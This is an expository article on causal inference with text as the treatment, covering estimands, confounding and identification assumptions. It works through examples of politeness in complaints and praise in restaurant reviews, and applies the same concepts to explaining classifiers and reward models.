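# Causal inference with text as treatment, and its use in explaining language models

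## Texts as causes, with people or models as readers

Causal inference studies how an outcome would change if someone changed one of its possible causes and left the rest alone. The cause is usually something like a drug or a training programme, but it can also be a property of a text, such as its politeness, its topic or a mention of military service. Social scientists study such properties to learn what makes people vote, buy or reply. Researchers who try to explain neural networks study how such properties affect a trained model's predictions, with the model as the reader.

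A typical question in social science is whether a polite complaint gets a faster reply. In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) studied complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an agency that forwards each complaint to the company concerned. They counted a response as timely if the company dealt with the complaint within 15 days. Polite complaints got a timely response 3.01 percentage points more often. The estimate rose to 6.30 points after the researchers adjusted for the product, the company and the rest of the text, and to 10.30 after they also relabelled complaints whose politeness their first measure had probably missed. The true effect in these data is unknown, so the spread mainly shows how much the estimate depends on the method. The sample consisted of matched pairs of one timely and one late case, so these differences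 do not apply directly to the bureau's ordinary caseload.

Researchers can also ask whether praising the food in a restaurant review raises a classifier's rating of it. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to rewrite real reviews so that only one aspect of the meal changed. In their toy example, a four-star review praises the lobster and the decor but complains of a rude waiter. When only the lobster becomes terrible, the rating drops to two stars. Across the real pairs, changing the food from bad to good raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average, and the predictions of a classifier built on BERT, an early language model, by 1.90. The figures were 0.98 and 1.42 for service, and 0.93 and 1.27 for ambiance. Abraham and colleagues describe the classifier's effects as well aligned with people's. That is fair for food, but the effect of service was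 about 45% larger for the classifier than for people.

### Potential outcomes and the average treatment effect

Both studies compare something that happened with something that did not. Statisticians write the two possibilities as potential outcomes. Let $T=1$ if a complaint is polite and $T=0$ if it is rude. Then $Y(1)$ is the outcome the complaint would get if it were polite, and $Y(0)$ is the outcome the same complaint would get if it were rude. If a company would answer the polite version in 10 days and the rude version in 14, the effect of politeness for that complaint is $10-14=-4$ days.

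Nobody can observe both numbers, because the customer sent only one version. This is the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it pushes researchers from single cases to averages. The average treatment effect (ATE) is

$$\text{ATE}=E[Y(1)-Y(0)],$$

the mean difference in outcome between having and lacking the property, other things held fixed. If the effects on three complaints are −4, −2 and 0 days, the ATE is −2 days. The ATE is an example of an estimand, the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate, and other estimands are possible for the same property.

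The obvious estimate, the average outcome of the polite complaints minus that of the rude ones, can be badly wrong, as an invented set of 200 complaints shows.

| Subject of complaint | Polite, answered in time | Rude, answered in time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | +10 points |
| Mortgage | 40 of 80 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | +20 points |
| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | −12 points |

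Politeness helps with both subjects, yet in the bottom row it appears to do harm. Mortgage complaints are slow to resolve, and people who complain about mortgages happen to write politely. The subject is a confounder, a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. The remedy is to compare like with like and then average, weighting each group by its share of all the complaints:

$$\text{ATE}=\sum_x P(X=x)\,\big(E[Y\mid T=1,X=x]-E[Y\mid T=0,X=x]\big).$$

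Here $X$ is the subject, and the sum is $0.5\times10+0.5\times20=15$ points. This is the backdoor adjustment formula. The name comes from causal diagrams, in which a non-causal path runs backwards from politeness to the subject and then forwards to the reply. Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020), in *Text and Causal Inference*, require that the variables in $X$ together block every such backdoor path and that none of them be a consequence of the treatment. Holding fixed the employee's mood after reading the complaint would break the second condition, since politeness may work by improving that mood.

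The formula gives the right answer only under assumptions. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, set out three.

Ignorability means that treatment is independent of the potential outcomes. Observational studies rely on a weaker, conditional form, which requires independence only among cases with the same $X$, so that no common cause of treatment and outcome remains after adjustment. Their example is a forum where users can show a female or a male icon beside their posts. Suppose the male icon is the default, only experienced users change it, and experienced users write posts that attract more likes. Posts with female icons will then look popular for reasons unrelated to the icon, and ignorability fails unless the analyst adjusts for experience.

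Overlap, also known as positivity, requires $0<P(T=1\mid X=x)<1$ for every value of $X$. If all 100 mortgage complaints had been polite, the table would have an empty cell, and we could not calculate how a rude one would have fared. Similarly, if every veteran in a set of candidate biographies is also a lawyer, we cannot separate the effects of the two descriptions.

Consistency requires that the outcome observed under a treatment is the potential outcome for that treatment. It fails if the treatment has several unrecorded versions with different effects, as when red and blue female icons draw different numbers of likes and nobody recorded the colour. It also fails if one case's treatment changes another case's outcome, which statisticians call interference. Social scientists often call the two requirements, no hidden versions and no interference, the stable unit treatment value assumption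 (SUTVA).

With these in hand the derivation takes three steps:

$$E[Y(1)]=E_X\big[E[Y(1)\mid X]\big]=E_X\big[E[Y(1)\mid X,T=1]\big]=E_X\big[E[Y\mid X,T=1]\big].$$

The first step splits the average by subject. The second uses ignorability, the assumption that within a subject such as credit cards, the polite complaints are a fair sample of how all the complaints would do if polite. The third uses consistency to replace a potential outcome with an observed one, and overlap to ensure that there are outcomes to observe. In the example, this gives $0.5\times90+0.5\times50=70$ per cent for polite complaints. The same steps give $0.5\times80+0.5\times30=55$ per cent for rude ones, so the difference is again 15 points.

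Weighting by propensity scores gives the same number. The propensity score is the probability that a text has the property, given what the analyst adjusts for. In the example, it is 0.2 for credit card complaints and 0.8 for mortgage complaints. The analyst weights each polite complaint by one over its propensity score, so the 18 timely credit card cases count five times each and the 40 timely mortgage cases count 1.25 times each. These weights add up to $90+50=140$ out of a total of 200, or 70 per cent. Rude complaints are weighted by one over the probability of being rude, which gives $(80+30)/200=55$ per cent. Keith and colleagues print a version of the formula that divides by the raw count of treated cases, which here would give a success rate of 140 per cent, though they note that other researchers divide by the sum of the weights. Propensity scores are useful when $X$ has too many values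 for a table, as it nearly always does when $X$ comes from text.

The size of the bias is hard to measure in real data, where the true effect is unknown, but it can be measured in simulations. Maiya (2021), in *CausalNLP*, took real Amazon reviews and generated artificial clicks, so that the true effect of a positive review was 15.88 points and the type of product acted as a confounder. The unadjusted difference in means was 7.72 points, though some of that shortfall probably comes from errors in measuring sentiment from the text. A simple regression that adjusted for the product and the words gave an estimate of 14.26 points.

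A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems. If a coin toss determines which icon a post carries, nothing about the author can influence the icon, and both icons occur among all kinds of post. Randomisation therefore guarantees ignorability and overlap. It does not guarantee consistency, because the icons can still be red or blue without the colour being recorded.

### Treatment, confounder or outcome

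Text can play several roles in a causal question, which the forum example from Feder and colleagues can illustrate. If the question is whether second-person pronouns make readers report a post as offensive, the text is the treatment. If it is whether the female icon reduces the number of likes a post gets, the text is a confounder, because some topics are both more common among women and less popular on the site. If it is whether a week's suspension makes a user less abusive than a day's, the text the user writes afterwards is the outcome. Text can also be a mediator, on the path between cause and effect. In Maiya's example, an author's gender influences upvotes partly through what the author writes.

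Text as outcome is the easiest of these to see in an experiment. In *How to make causal inferences using texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022) told survey respondents about a man convicted of entering the United States illegally. Some learned that he had earlier served time for a violent crime, others that he had never been in prison. All of them then wrote in their own words what the government should do. Those who heard of the violent crime wrote more about maximal punishment and deportation. The treatment is a fact the researchers control, and the difficulty is reducing free text to categories. Egami and colleagues call the rule for doing this a codebook function. It assigns a label to each text, and either a person or a program can apply it.

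When text is a confounder, it often stands in for something the researcher did not record. In the main example from Keith and colleagues, a study of smoking and life expectancy lacks the participants' occupations but has their social media posts, which might be used to infer them. In other studies, the text itself is the confounder. For example, the content of a post on the Chinese platform Weibo may influence both whether censors remove it and how much its author posts later.

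Text as treatment is harder than either, because the same document contains both the treatment and possible confounders. In the complaints study, the treatment is politeness, but a researcher cannot assign it without also giving the complaint some subject, length and mood, which are possible confounders.

The literature on these problems is young. Fong and Grimmer (2016), in *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*, randomly assigned politicians' biographies to respondents and found that being a lawyer or career politician lowered respondents' evaluations, while military service and advanced degrees raised them. In 2020, Keith and colleagues reviewed the scattered work on text as a confounder. A year later, a survey by Feder and colleagues connected the social scientists' problems to those of researchers trying to make language models more robust and easier to explain.

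### A trained model in the reader's place

Research on explaining models had by then adopted the same vocabulary. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the effect of a concept on an image classifier's output as an ordinary average treatment effect. *CausaLM* (2020) applied the idea to language, to study what a given model would have predicted had conditions been different. The terms of the two fields correspond as follows.

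| Study of human readers | Explanation of a model |
|---|---|
| Reader: a voter, an employee who handles complaints | Explained model: a classifier or language model |
| Response: a vote, a rating, the time to a reply | Prediction: a score, a label, a generated answer |
| Property of the text: politeness, military service | Concept: praise of the food, politeness |
| Corpus: the complaints or biographies that people read | Evaluation texts: the inputs on which the researcher runs the model |

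Sometimes the same text property is studied with both people and models as readers. In *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026), the treatment is the user's politeness and the outcome is the length of an AI agent's reply. Users who tried to engage the agent got the longest answers, polite users got shorter ones, and brusquely efficient users got the shortest.

People and models are closely parallel as readers, but they differ in ways that matter for causal inference. The most obvious difference is that human ratings take much more work to collect. Five people rated each of the 15,089 texts in CEBaB, which makes about 75,000 star ratings, not counting the aspect labels. A classifier of BERT's size can score the whole collection in minutes, and then score any other text the researcher writes. More important, the classifier is in the same state when it scores each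 text in a pair, whereas a person who has read a polite complaint cannot then read the rude version as if for the first time.

A model also has no say in what it processes, and nothing reaches it except its input. Compare the complaints data. Egami and colleagues, who analysed complaints to the same bureau, warn that members of minorities may get slower responses and may also write about particular subjects. A company can learn who a customer is from its own files, so the customer's identity can affect the reply without leaving a trace in the complaint. With a text classifier this cannot happen. As Goyal and colleagues point out for images, a fixed classifier's output depends on the concepts only through the input itself. Swap the author and keep every word, and the score stays the same. (If a deployed system adds the user's name or earlier purchases to the prompt, then those are part of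 the text and the analyst has to treat them so.)

One query also does not normally affect the next, because a classifier keeps no memory between inputs. Human readers are less independent. Employees have queues and get tired, and a rater who has just read three furious reviews may find the fourth mild. Chat systems are an exception among models when they keep the earlier conversation as context. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) compared polite and impolite prompts across several languages and models, and reports that the tone of the earlier conversation affected answer quality more than the tone of the current prompt did. The politeness of the new prompt also made less difference after an impolite history. For clean comparisons, researchers must therefore open a fresh conversation for every text or count the whole history as part of the treatment.

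A classifier also gives the same text the same score every time, so there is no need for five raters. When a language model draws its answers at random, the researcher can repeat the query and average the answers, or in some cases read the probabilities directly. The model itself can vary between training runs. Abraham and colleagues trained their classifier five times from different random starting points, and the effect of good food had a standard deviation of only 0.03 stars across the five copies. For that model and task, it hardly matters which copy one explains, though this may not hold elsewhere.

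Finally, anyone who has the model's weights can inspect its internal representations, measure how the output responds to small changes in one, or alter one and see how the prediction changes, and nothing comparable is possible with voters. Feder and colleagues note that this sometimes lets a researcher compute a counterfactual prediction without writing a new text.

These differences change which parts of the causal problem are unobserved. Let $X(t)$ be the counterfactual text, as it would have been with the property set to $t$ and the rest kept, and let $f$ be the model. The potential outcome is then $Y(t)=f(X(t))$. With human readers, both the counterfactual text and the response to it are missing. With a model, only the text is missing, because $f$ supplies the response once somebody has produced $X(t)$. Feder and colleagues describe a classifier that finds diagnoses in patients' records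 from several hospitals, each with its own writing style. To learn whether the hospital's style affects the prediction, one needs a record that doesn't exist, the one that the same patient with the same illness would have had at another hospital.

Producing such texts by hand is slow, and it isn't always clear what to write. CEBaB began with 2,299 reviews, and paid editors wrote the more than 12,000 other texts in it. Of the edits, 99 per cent had a majority label that matched the goal, but many changed a large part of the wording. Restaurant reviews are also an easy case. Feder and colleagues ask what it would mean to turn American English into British English while holding everything else constant. "Colors" clearly becomes "colours", but it is less clear whether "congress" should become "parliament". The answer depends on whether the subject matter counts as a consequence of the locale,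 which can't be determined from the model's weights.

Access to a model without memory guarantees the standard assumptions only in part. It rules out interference, which is one half of consistency, and it secures ignorability against every common cause outside the text. The other half of consistency can still fail, because there are many ways to be polite and the model may respond differently to each. Confounding inside the text also remains possible. Suppose a model adds two stars for good food and one for good service, and that 80 per cent of the reviews that praise the food also praise the service, against 20 per cent of those that criticise the food. Comparing average scores then gives an estimated effect of good food of $2+(0.8-0.2)\times1=2.6$ stars, and scoring more reviews does not remove the 0.6-star error.

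Using a model as the reader only partly solves the problem of overlap. If no review in the collection combines superb food with a filthy dining room, a researcher with only human ratings has no data on that combination, while a researcher with a model can write such a review and have the model score it. But the more unusual the invented review, the less reason there is to think its score reflects how the model scores the reviews it ordinarily gets.

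## Which effect of a property is meant

In the star-rating example above, praise of the food added two stars to every review, so its effect had only one correct value. In most classifiers, a property's effect varies from text to text. If praise of the food raises the rating more in a review that also praises the waiter, its effect has several correct values, depending on which reviews we average over and what else we allow to change.

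Those values can be far apart. For example, suppose a classifier scores each restaurant review between 0 and 1 for how likely the writer is to recommend the restaurant. Let $Z=1$ if the review praises the food and $B=1$ if it praises the service, and assume that nothing else in the text affects the score.

| Review | Share of the corpus | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Praises food and service ($Z=1, B=1$) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
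| Praises only the food ($Z=1, B=0$) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Praises only the service ($Z=0, B=1$) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Praises neither ($Z=0, B=0$) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The score is $f(z,b)$. Praise of the food raises the score by $0.9-0.6=0.3$ in reviews that praise the service and by $0.4-0.3=0.1$ in reviews that do not.

### Averages over the rest of the text

Praise of the food is what Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, call a latent treatment, because nobody can change it except by changing the text. They define its average treatment effect by comparing texts with and without the property at each value of the other properties, and then averaging over those values:

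$$\text{ATE}=\sum_b\big(E[Y(1,b)]-E[Y(0,b)]\big)\,P(B=b).$$

$Y(z,b)$ is the response to a text with $Z=z$ and $B=b$, where $B$ covers everything else in the text that affects the response. For our classifier, $B$ is only whether the review praises the service. Half of the reviews do, so the ATE is $0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.1=0.20$. This measures how strongly the classifier responds to praise of the food across the whole corpus. The ATE depends on the texts as well as the classifier, because the weights are the shares of reviews that do and do not praise the service. On a site where 90 per cent of reviews praise the service, the same classifier would have an ATE of $0.9\times0.3+0.1\times0.1=0.28$.

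Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, average only over the texts that have the property. They call the result a controlled direct effect, which in the notation of the example is

$$\text{CDE}=\sum_b\big(f(1,b)-f(0,b)\big)\,P(B=b\mid Z=1).$$

Of the reviews that praise the food, 80 per cent also praise the service, so the average effect of praising the food in these reviews is $0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.1=0.26$. Removing the praise of the food from them, and changing nothing else, would lower their scores by 0.26 on average. Statisticians call this the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT).

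The effect on the untreated (ATU) is the same average over the reviews that lack the property, $0.2\times0.3+0.8\times0.1=0.14$, only slightly more than half of 0.26. A restaurant needs this figure to estimate what it would gain if its silent or unhappy customers praised the food.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) define all three averages for a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. Making a helpful answer unhelpful may lower the score by more than making an unhelpful answer helpful raises it, and they point out that people's preferences are often lopsided in the same way. The ATE is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of texts in each group. Here that is $0.5\times0.26+0.5\times0.14=0.20$.

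The choice matters when comparing published figures. Pryzant and colleagues' estimates for politeness, which reached 10.30 percentage points, average over all the complaints. Gui and Veitch analysed complaints to the same bureau and estimated that politeness raises the chance of a timely response by 20.0 points, but they averaged over only the polite complaints, so the two figures measure different effects. This cannot explain the whole gap, because the unadjusted differences, which don't depend on the choice of average, also disagree. Gui and Veitch's is −3.8 points, against +3.01 in the earlier study. The two analyses must also have used different complaints or different labels.

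Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, put the choice into the definition itself. Their isolated effect holds the rest of the text to the same distribution $P^*$ with and without the property, and the researcher picks $P^*$:

$$\tau^*=E_{B\sim P^*}\big[Y(1,B)-Y(0,B)\big].$$

If $P^*$ is the whole corpus, the isolated effect is Fong and Grimmer's ATE. If $P^*$ is the rest of the text in reviews that praise the food, the isolated effect is the effect on the treated. For our classifier, the formula reduces to $0.1+0.2q$, where $q$ is the share of reviews in $P^*$ that praise the service, so every isolated effect lies between 0.1 and 0.3.

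The upper end is the effect for a single pair of reviews that both praise the service, $0.9-0.6=0.30$. It is the right answer when a restaurant owner asks why one such review got a high score. Most text experiments in political science also measure this kind of effect. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 29 survey experiments and found that 97 per cent used only one text per condition. Such an experiment yields a local effect, one that holds for those particular texts, however many respondents it recruits.

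Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, raise two objections to estimating the effects of exact texts. Suppose a lecturer wants to know how the wording of a course description affects enrolment. Hardly any description occurs twice, so the effect of swapping one exact paragraph for another cannot be estimated from past enrolments. Knowing that effect would also be of little use, since nobody wants every course to have the same description. When the reader is a model, only the second objection remains, and the researcher can meet it by scoring many pairs of texts and averaging the scores.

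### When praise of the food brings praise of the service

The raw difference in average scores lies outside the range of isolated effects. Reviews that praise the food score $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.4=0.80$ on average and the others score $0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.3=0.36$, a difference of 0.44. Of this, 0.26 is the effect on the treated. The remaining 0.18 arises because reviews that praise the food also praise the service 60 percentage points more often, and praising the service without the food raises the score by 0.3.

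The raw difference is a misleading measure of what the classifier relies on. For the service, the same calculation gives a raw difference of 0.52 and an ATE of 0.40. The raw differences make the food seem almost as important as the service, but the food's ATE is only half as large.

Yet 0.44 is the right answer to some questions. Lin and colleagues call the corresponding quantity the natural effect, the joint effect of a property and whatever usually accompanies it. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, describe it as the effect of exposure to documents that carry a label, and write it as

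$$\tau_d=E[Y(1,z)-Y(0,z')],$$

where the other properties may take one value, $z$, in the documents with the label and another, $z'$, in those without. A researcher can estimate it by handing out existing documents at random. It suits anyone who selects texts without rewriting them, such as a website that decides to show only reviews that praise the food. It does not suit someone who has to decide what to change. Lin and colleagues give the example of machine-written texts in which factual errors tend to occur together with inflammatory language. The natural effect of the errors does not show whether to correct the errors, tone down the language or do both.

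The raw difference can also be a causal effect of the praise itself. Suppose that a good meal puts people in a generous mood, so that once they have praised the food they go on to praise the waiter, and that this accounts for the whole gap between 20 and 80 per cent. Praise of the service is then a mediator, and the total effect of praising the food is

$$E[f(1,B(1))-f(0,B(0))]=0.80-0.36=0.44,$$

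where $B(z)$ is what the reviewer would say about the service if $Z$ were $z$. One part of this is direct. With the service left as it would have been without praise of the food, the direct effect is 0.14, and the change in the service adds the other 0.30. With the service left as it would have been with praise of the food, the direct effect is 0.26 and the service adds 0.18.

Suppose instead that well-run restaurants hire both good cooks and good waiters, and that this is the only reason the two kinds of praise occur together. Making reviewers praise the food would then not change what they say about the service, and the average effect would be 0.20. The two stories have the same reviews, scores and classifier, and differ only in how people come to write reviews.

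In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) give a rule for rewriting text that depends on which effect the researcher wants. The researcher first draws a causal graph of the concepts. The rewriter then changes the chosen concept, holds its confounders fixed and lets its mediators change in response. If the researcher wants only the direct effect, the rewriter holds the mediators fixed too.

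### The causal concept effect

The causal concept effect, or CaCE, inherits these choices. Goyal and colleagues define it, for a binary concept $C$ and a classifier $f$, as

$$\text{CaCE}=E_g[f(X)\mid do(C=1)]-E_g[f(X)\mid do(C=0)].$$

$do(C=1)$ means that someone sets the concept to 1, rather than observing that it is 1. The subscript $g$ stands for the process that turns concepts into an input. In their equations, a random draw fixes all the concepts, the researcher overwrites one and leaves the others, and then $g$ produces the image. On that definition, our classifier's CaCE is 0.20, even if praise of the food leads reviewers to praise the service. Under Gat and colleagues' rule, which lets mediators change, it would be 0.44. Two researchers could therefore correctly report different "CaCE" values for the same concept and classifier.

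The process $g$ also matters. Goyal and colleagues contrast pasting a fixed picture of a car into a street scene with the natural process that puts cars in streets. The equivalent for text would be comparing the insertion of "The food was great" into every review with having each reviewer rewrite the whole review after a better meal. A classifier's output may well differ between the two.

Abraham and colleagues define an individual version for a review $x$ written in a particular situation $u$, such as one diner's evening:

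$$\text{ICaCE}(x,c')=E[f(X)\mid do(C=c'),U=u]-f(x).$$

The first term is an average because the same evening, with better food, could have led to many different reviews. In practice, a single edited review $x'$ is used in place of the average, and the effect is computed as $f(x')-f(x)$. For our classifier, adding praise of the food raises $f$ by 0.3 or 0.1, depending on the service.

Averaging these differences estimates the CaCE, but the estimate depends on which reviews the pairs start from. If every pair starts from a review that lacks praise of the food, the average is 0.14. Gat and colleagues' estimator averages over all the texts in the dataset, with and without the property, so it gives 0.20.

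When a concept has more than two values, its effect depends on which values are compared. A review without praise for the food may criticize the food or not mention it. In an example from Abraham and colleagues, a four-star review that praises the lobster drops to two stars if it calls the lobster terrible instead, and to three if it doesn't mention the food. Praise therefore adds two stars compared with criticism, but only one compared with not mentioning the food.

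### The writer's intent and the reader's perception

All these definitions assume that a review either praises the food or does not. A writer may mean one thing, however, and the reader may see another. Pryzant and colleagues therefore define two effects, with $T$ for the property that the writer intends and $\tilde T$ for the property that the reader perceives:

$$\psi^{\text{writer}}=E[Y\mid do(T=1)]-E[Y\mid do(T=0)],$$
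$$\psi^{\text{reader}}=E[Y\mid do(\tilde T=1)]-E[Y\mid do(\tilde T=0)].$$

They want the writer's effect, because it corresponds to something that one could do, namely tell people to write politely. But the outcome depends on what the reader sees, so the reader's effect is easier to reach from data. Their theorem makes the two equal if intent and perception always agree, $T=\tilde T$. (Its other conditions, that the text accounts for all confounding and that overlap holds, are there to identify the reader's effect.)

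When readers and writers disagree about whether a text has a property, the effect of the intended property is usually smaller than the effect of the perceived one. Suppose readers miss praise of the food in a tenth of the reviews where the writer intended it and see it in a tenth of the reviews where the writer intended none, and that these error rates don't depend on what the writer says about the service. If perceived praise has an effect of 0.20, intended praise has an effect of $(0.9-0.1)\times0.20=0.16$.

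Pryzant and colleagues defend the agreement condition for product reviews with star ratings, since a reviewer who gives five stars is deliberately telling readers that the product is good. The condition is more doubtful for politeness, because a customer may write "with all due respect" sincerely and still strike the employee as hostile.

Agreement about the property does not seem sufficient either. Imagine that a site asks reviewers to praise the food, and that those who comply become more enthusiastic and praise the service too, so that praise of the service rises from 20 to 80 per cent. Every reader correctly perceives the praise of the food. The request raises the average score by 0.44, whereas a change in perceived praise of the food alone would raise it by 0.20. For the two effects to be equal, the request must also change nothing else that readers notice. Pryzant and colleagues' diagram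 allows such side effects, because the writer's intent affects the text, which in turn affects the reader's other perceptions.

Fong and Grimmer avoid the question of agreement by defining the property through the text alone. Their codebook function classifies each advertisement as negative or not. They leave out the author's intentions, reasoning that these can affect viewers only through the advertisement's content. If a viewer misses the attack, the advertisement still counts as negative, but the effect should be interpreted differently. Intent, content and perception nearly coincide when a word list defines the property, and Neubrander and colleagues argue that one can then reasonably assume that readers recognise the words.

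Which version to use depends on who will act on the result. Someone who advises people writing complaints needs the effect of intent, including misunderstandings and side effects. A psychologist who studies how employees react to courtesy needs the effect of perception. A regulator who decides what advertisements may contain needs the effect of the text's content.

Readers also disagree with one another. Wibisono and Wang allow for this by giving each text a score $s(x)$, which can be read as the share of raters who would say the text has the property. They then compare two ways of drawing texts, without setting a threshold on the score. The two are alike except that one favours texts in proportion to $s(x)$ and the other in proportion to $1-s(x)$.

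Suppose two versions of a review are equally common and both praise the service. In the first, 80 per cent of raters see praise of the food, and the classifier's score is 0.9. In the second, 20 per cent see it, and the score is 0.6. The first way of drawing gives an average score of $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.6=0.84$, and the second gives $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.6=0.66$, so the effect is 0.18. Labelling each version yes or no by majority would have given 0.30. On this definition, a property has a smaller effect when the texts express it less clearly, even if the classifier stays the same.

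### Whether the rest of the text can stay the same

Each isolated effect assumes that one property changes while the others stay fixed, which is sometimes hard to imagine. For example, it is hard to see how a campaign advertisement could attack an opponent and keep a positive tone. Fong and Grimmer allow that this might be possible, but they advise against adjusting for tone because they see it as a consequence of making a negative advertisement, and therefore as part of the treatment.

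This is the mediator question again. Suppose an attack lowers turnout by two points and the ominous tone that goes with it lowers turnout by another four. A campaign deciding whether to attack at all should expect turnout to fall by six points. A campaign that has already decided to attack and is choosing between a grim script and a funny one needs to know the two effects separately. Fong and Grimmer's advice fits the first campaign better than the second.

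Other combinations are impossible by definition. Goyal and colleagues note that their equations fail when concepts exclude one another. A researcher can't change a complaint's subject from a credit card to a mortgage and keep it about a credit card, or add praise of the food to a review and keep it "entirely negative". In such cases, they have to drop one of the two properties or redefine the treatment as a switch from one to the other.

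"Everything else" also cannot mean every other property that someone could define. Fong and Grimmer construct a second property by copying the treatment and switching the labels of a fifth of the texts in each group. The new property is correlated with the treatment and appears to affect the outcome, but holding it fixed would make no sense because it is only a garbled copy of the treatment. They therefore assume that some set of other properties, together with the treatment, accounts for how people respond on average, and they advise researchers to focus on properties that are conceptually distinct from the treatment.

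Holding the entire text fixed fails for a simpler reason. Fong and Grimmer object to a formula that they attribute to Pryzant and colleagues:

$$E_X\big[E[Y\mid g(X)=1,X]-E[Y\mid g(X)=0,X]\big].$$

Here $g$ is the codebook function. A given text $X$ either has the property or lacks it. If $X$ is a review that praises the food, the second term is the average response to that same review among cases where it does not praise the food. There are no such cases, so the quantity is undefined, and more data would not help.

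The objection is correct about the formula, but Pryzant and colleagues' published theorem is slightly different. It conditions on a function of the text that captures the other things readers perceive, and requires that texts with and without the property both occur at each value of that function.

Gui and Veitch give a fuller answer by dividing the text into three parts: one that depends only on the property, one that depends only on the other properties, and one that depends on both. Their estimand holds the last two fixed and discards the first. In "Delicious lobster, friendly waiter", the word "delicious" might be the part that depends only on praise of the food. The rest, a lobster and a friendly waiter, also occurs in reviews that criticise the food, so there are reviews of both kinds to compare. This is why the title of their paper calls the violation of overlap "apparent". The effect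 is "direct" because it excludes any effect the property has through the part that depends on both.

The answer works only if such a division exists. If reviewers praise lobster as "buttery" and chips as "crisp", the words of praise depend on the dish as well as the verdict. Those words then belong to the part that stays fixed. A reader can tell from that part that the review praises the food, so overlap really is violated.

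When the reader is a trained model, the effect is the difference between its scores for two texts, so the undefined term does not arise. Someone still has to decide which words the two texts should share.

### Whose reading counts when the reader is a model

A sentiment classifier outputs only a score for the whole review, which does not show whether the classifier treated a sentence as praise of the food. $\tilde T$ therefore has no obvious counterpart, and the property has to be defined another way.

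In CEBaB, five crowdworkers labelled what each review said about the food, and the effect is the change in the classifier's score when their label changes. This is Fong and Grimmer's approach, with the crowdworkers' labels in place of a codebook, and it does not require the classifier to process reviews as people do. For example, people recognise "Great lobster, if you like rubber" as a complaint. Suppose that an editor changes it to "Great lobster, and so tender" and the score hardly moves, because the classifier responds mainly to the word "great". The individual effect is then close to zero. The label is still correct, and the small effect shows that the classifier did not detect the sarcasm.

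Researchers can also define the property by what happens inside a model. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) start from human labels such as civil and uncivil. They then look for features that go with the label using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The chosen feature becomes the treatment. They measure its strength in a text by how closely the model's activity, averaged over the words, points in the feature's direction.

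Under such a definition, a feature for praise might be equally strong in both sentences about the lobster, and the edit would then not count as a change in the treatment. This suits a researcher who wants to know what the feature does, but it is less useful to a restaurant owner who wants to know whether good food affects the classifier's output, because the owner means good food as people describe it. Feldman and colleagues also warn that strengthening a feature rarely changes just one thing in the resulting text, so they do not treat the new texts as true counterfactuals.

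When a language model does the rewriting, its instructions partly define which effect is measured. Reber and colleagues compare a request to make an answer more helpful with a request to do so by adding relevant information or clarification. The second request is more precise, but it may also produce longer answers. A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores could therefore show a larger effect of "helpfulness" under the second request, so researchers should report the exact instruction along with the effect.

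## Other properties of the same text as confounders

A text has many properties at once, so texts with and without a given property usually differ in other ways too. For example, answers may get longer as they become more helpful. Fong and Grimmer show that randomly assigning texts to readers does not solve this problem, even though randomised experiments are the standard remedy for confounding.

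In a text experiment, researchers randomly assign texts to readers, but the treatment is only one property of each text. Suppose a researcher shows each voter a randomly chosen campaign advertisement to find out whether attacks on an opponent lower turnout. The voters who see an attack will resemble the other voters, but the advertisements that attack may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, they may say less about policy, which could itself lower turnout.

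In a causal diagram, the text $X$ determines both the treatment $Z$, here an attack, and the text's other properties $B$, and both $Z$ and $B$ affect the response $Y$. A backdoor path therefore runs from $Z$ back to $X$ and then through $B$ to $Y$. Randomly assigning texts removes the arrows into $X$, such as the influence of a voter's politics on what the voter watches, but the backdoor path contains none of those arrows, so it stays open. Neubrander and colleagues likewise treat the property of interest and its confounders as deterministic functions of the same words.

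### When a difference in means is enough

Fong and Grimmer set out four assumptions under which the plain difference in average response equals the average treatment effect.

One assumption is that each reader's response depends only on the text they receive. This fails if voters discuss the advertisements with each other.

Another assumption is that the text a reader gets is independent of how that reader would respond, and that every text has some chance of being read. This often fails outside experiments. For instance, strong partisans may react more to negative advertisements and also watch channels that show fewer of them. Random assignment guarantees this assumption but does not help satisfy the remaining two.

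The next assumption is that, for some set of other properties $B$, two texts that agree on $Z$ and $B$ get the same response on average. Every value of $B$ must also occur both in texts with the treatment and in texts without it. If some property can occur only in an attack, the researcher can treat it as part of the definition of an attack.

The last assumption is the most demanding. It requires either that $Z$ and $B$ are independent across the texts people read, or that $B$ makes no difference to the average response.

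Their Proposition 1 states that the difference in means is then correct. To see what each assumption contributes, take the average response to advertisements that attack:

$$\begin{aligned}E[Y\mid Z=1]&=\sum_b E[Y\mid Z=1,B=b]\,P(B=b\mid Z=1)\\&=\sum_b E[Y(1,b)]\,P(B=b\mid Z=1)\\&=\sum_b E[Y(1,b)]\,P(B=b).\end{aligned}$$

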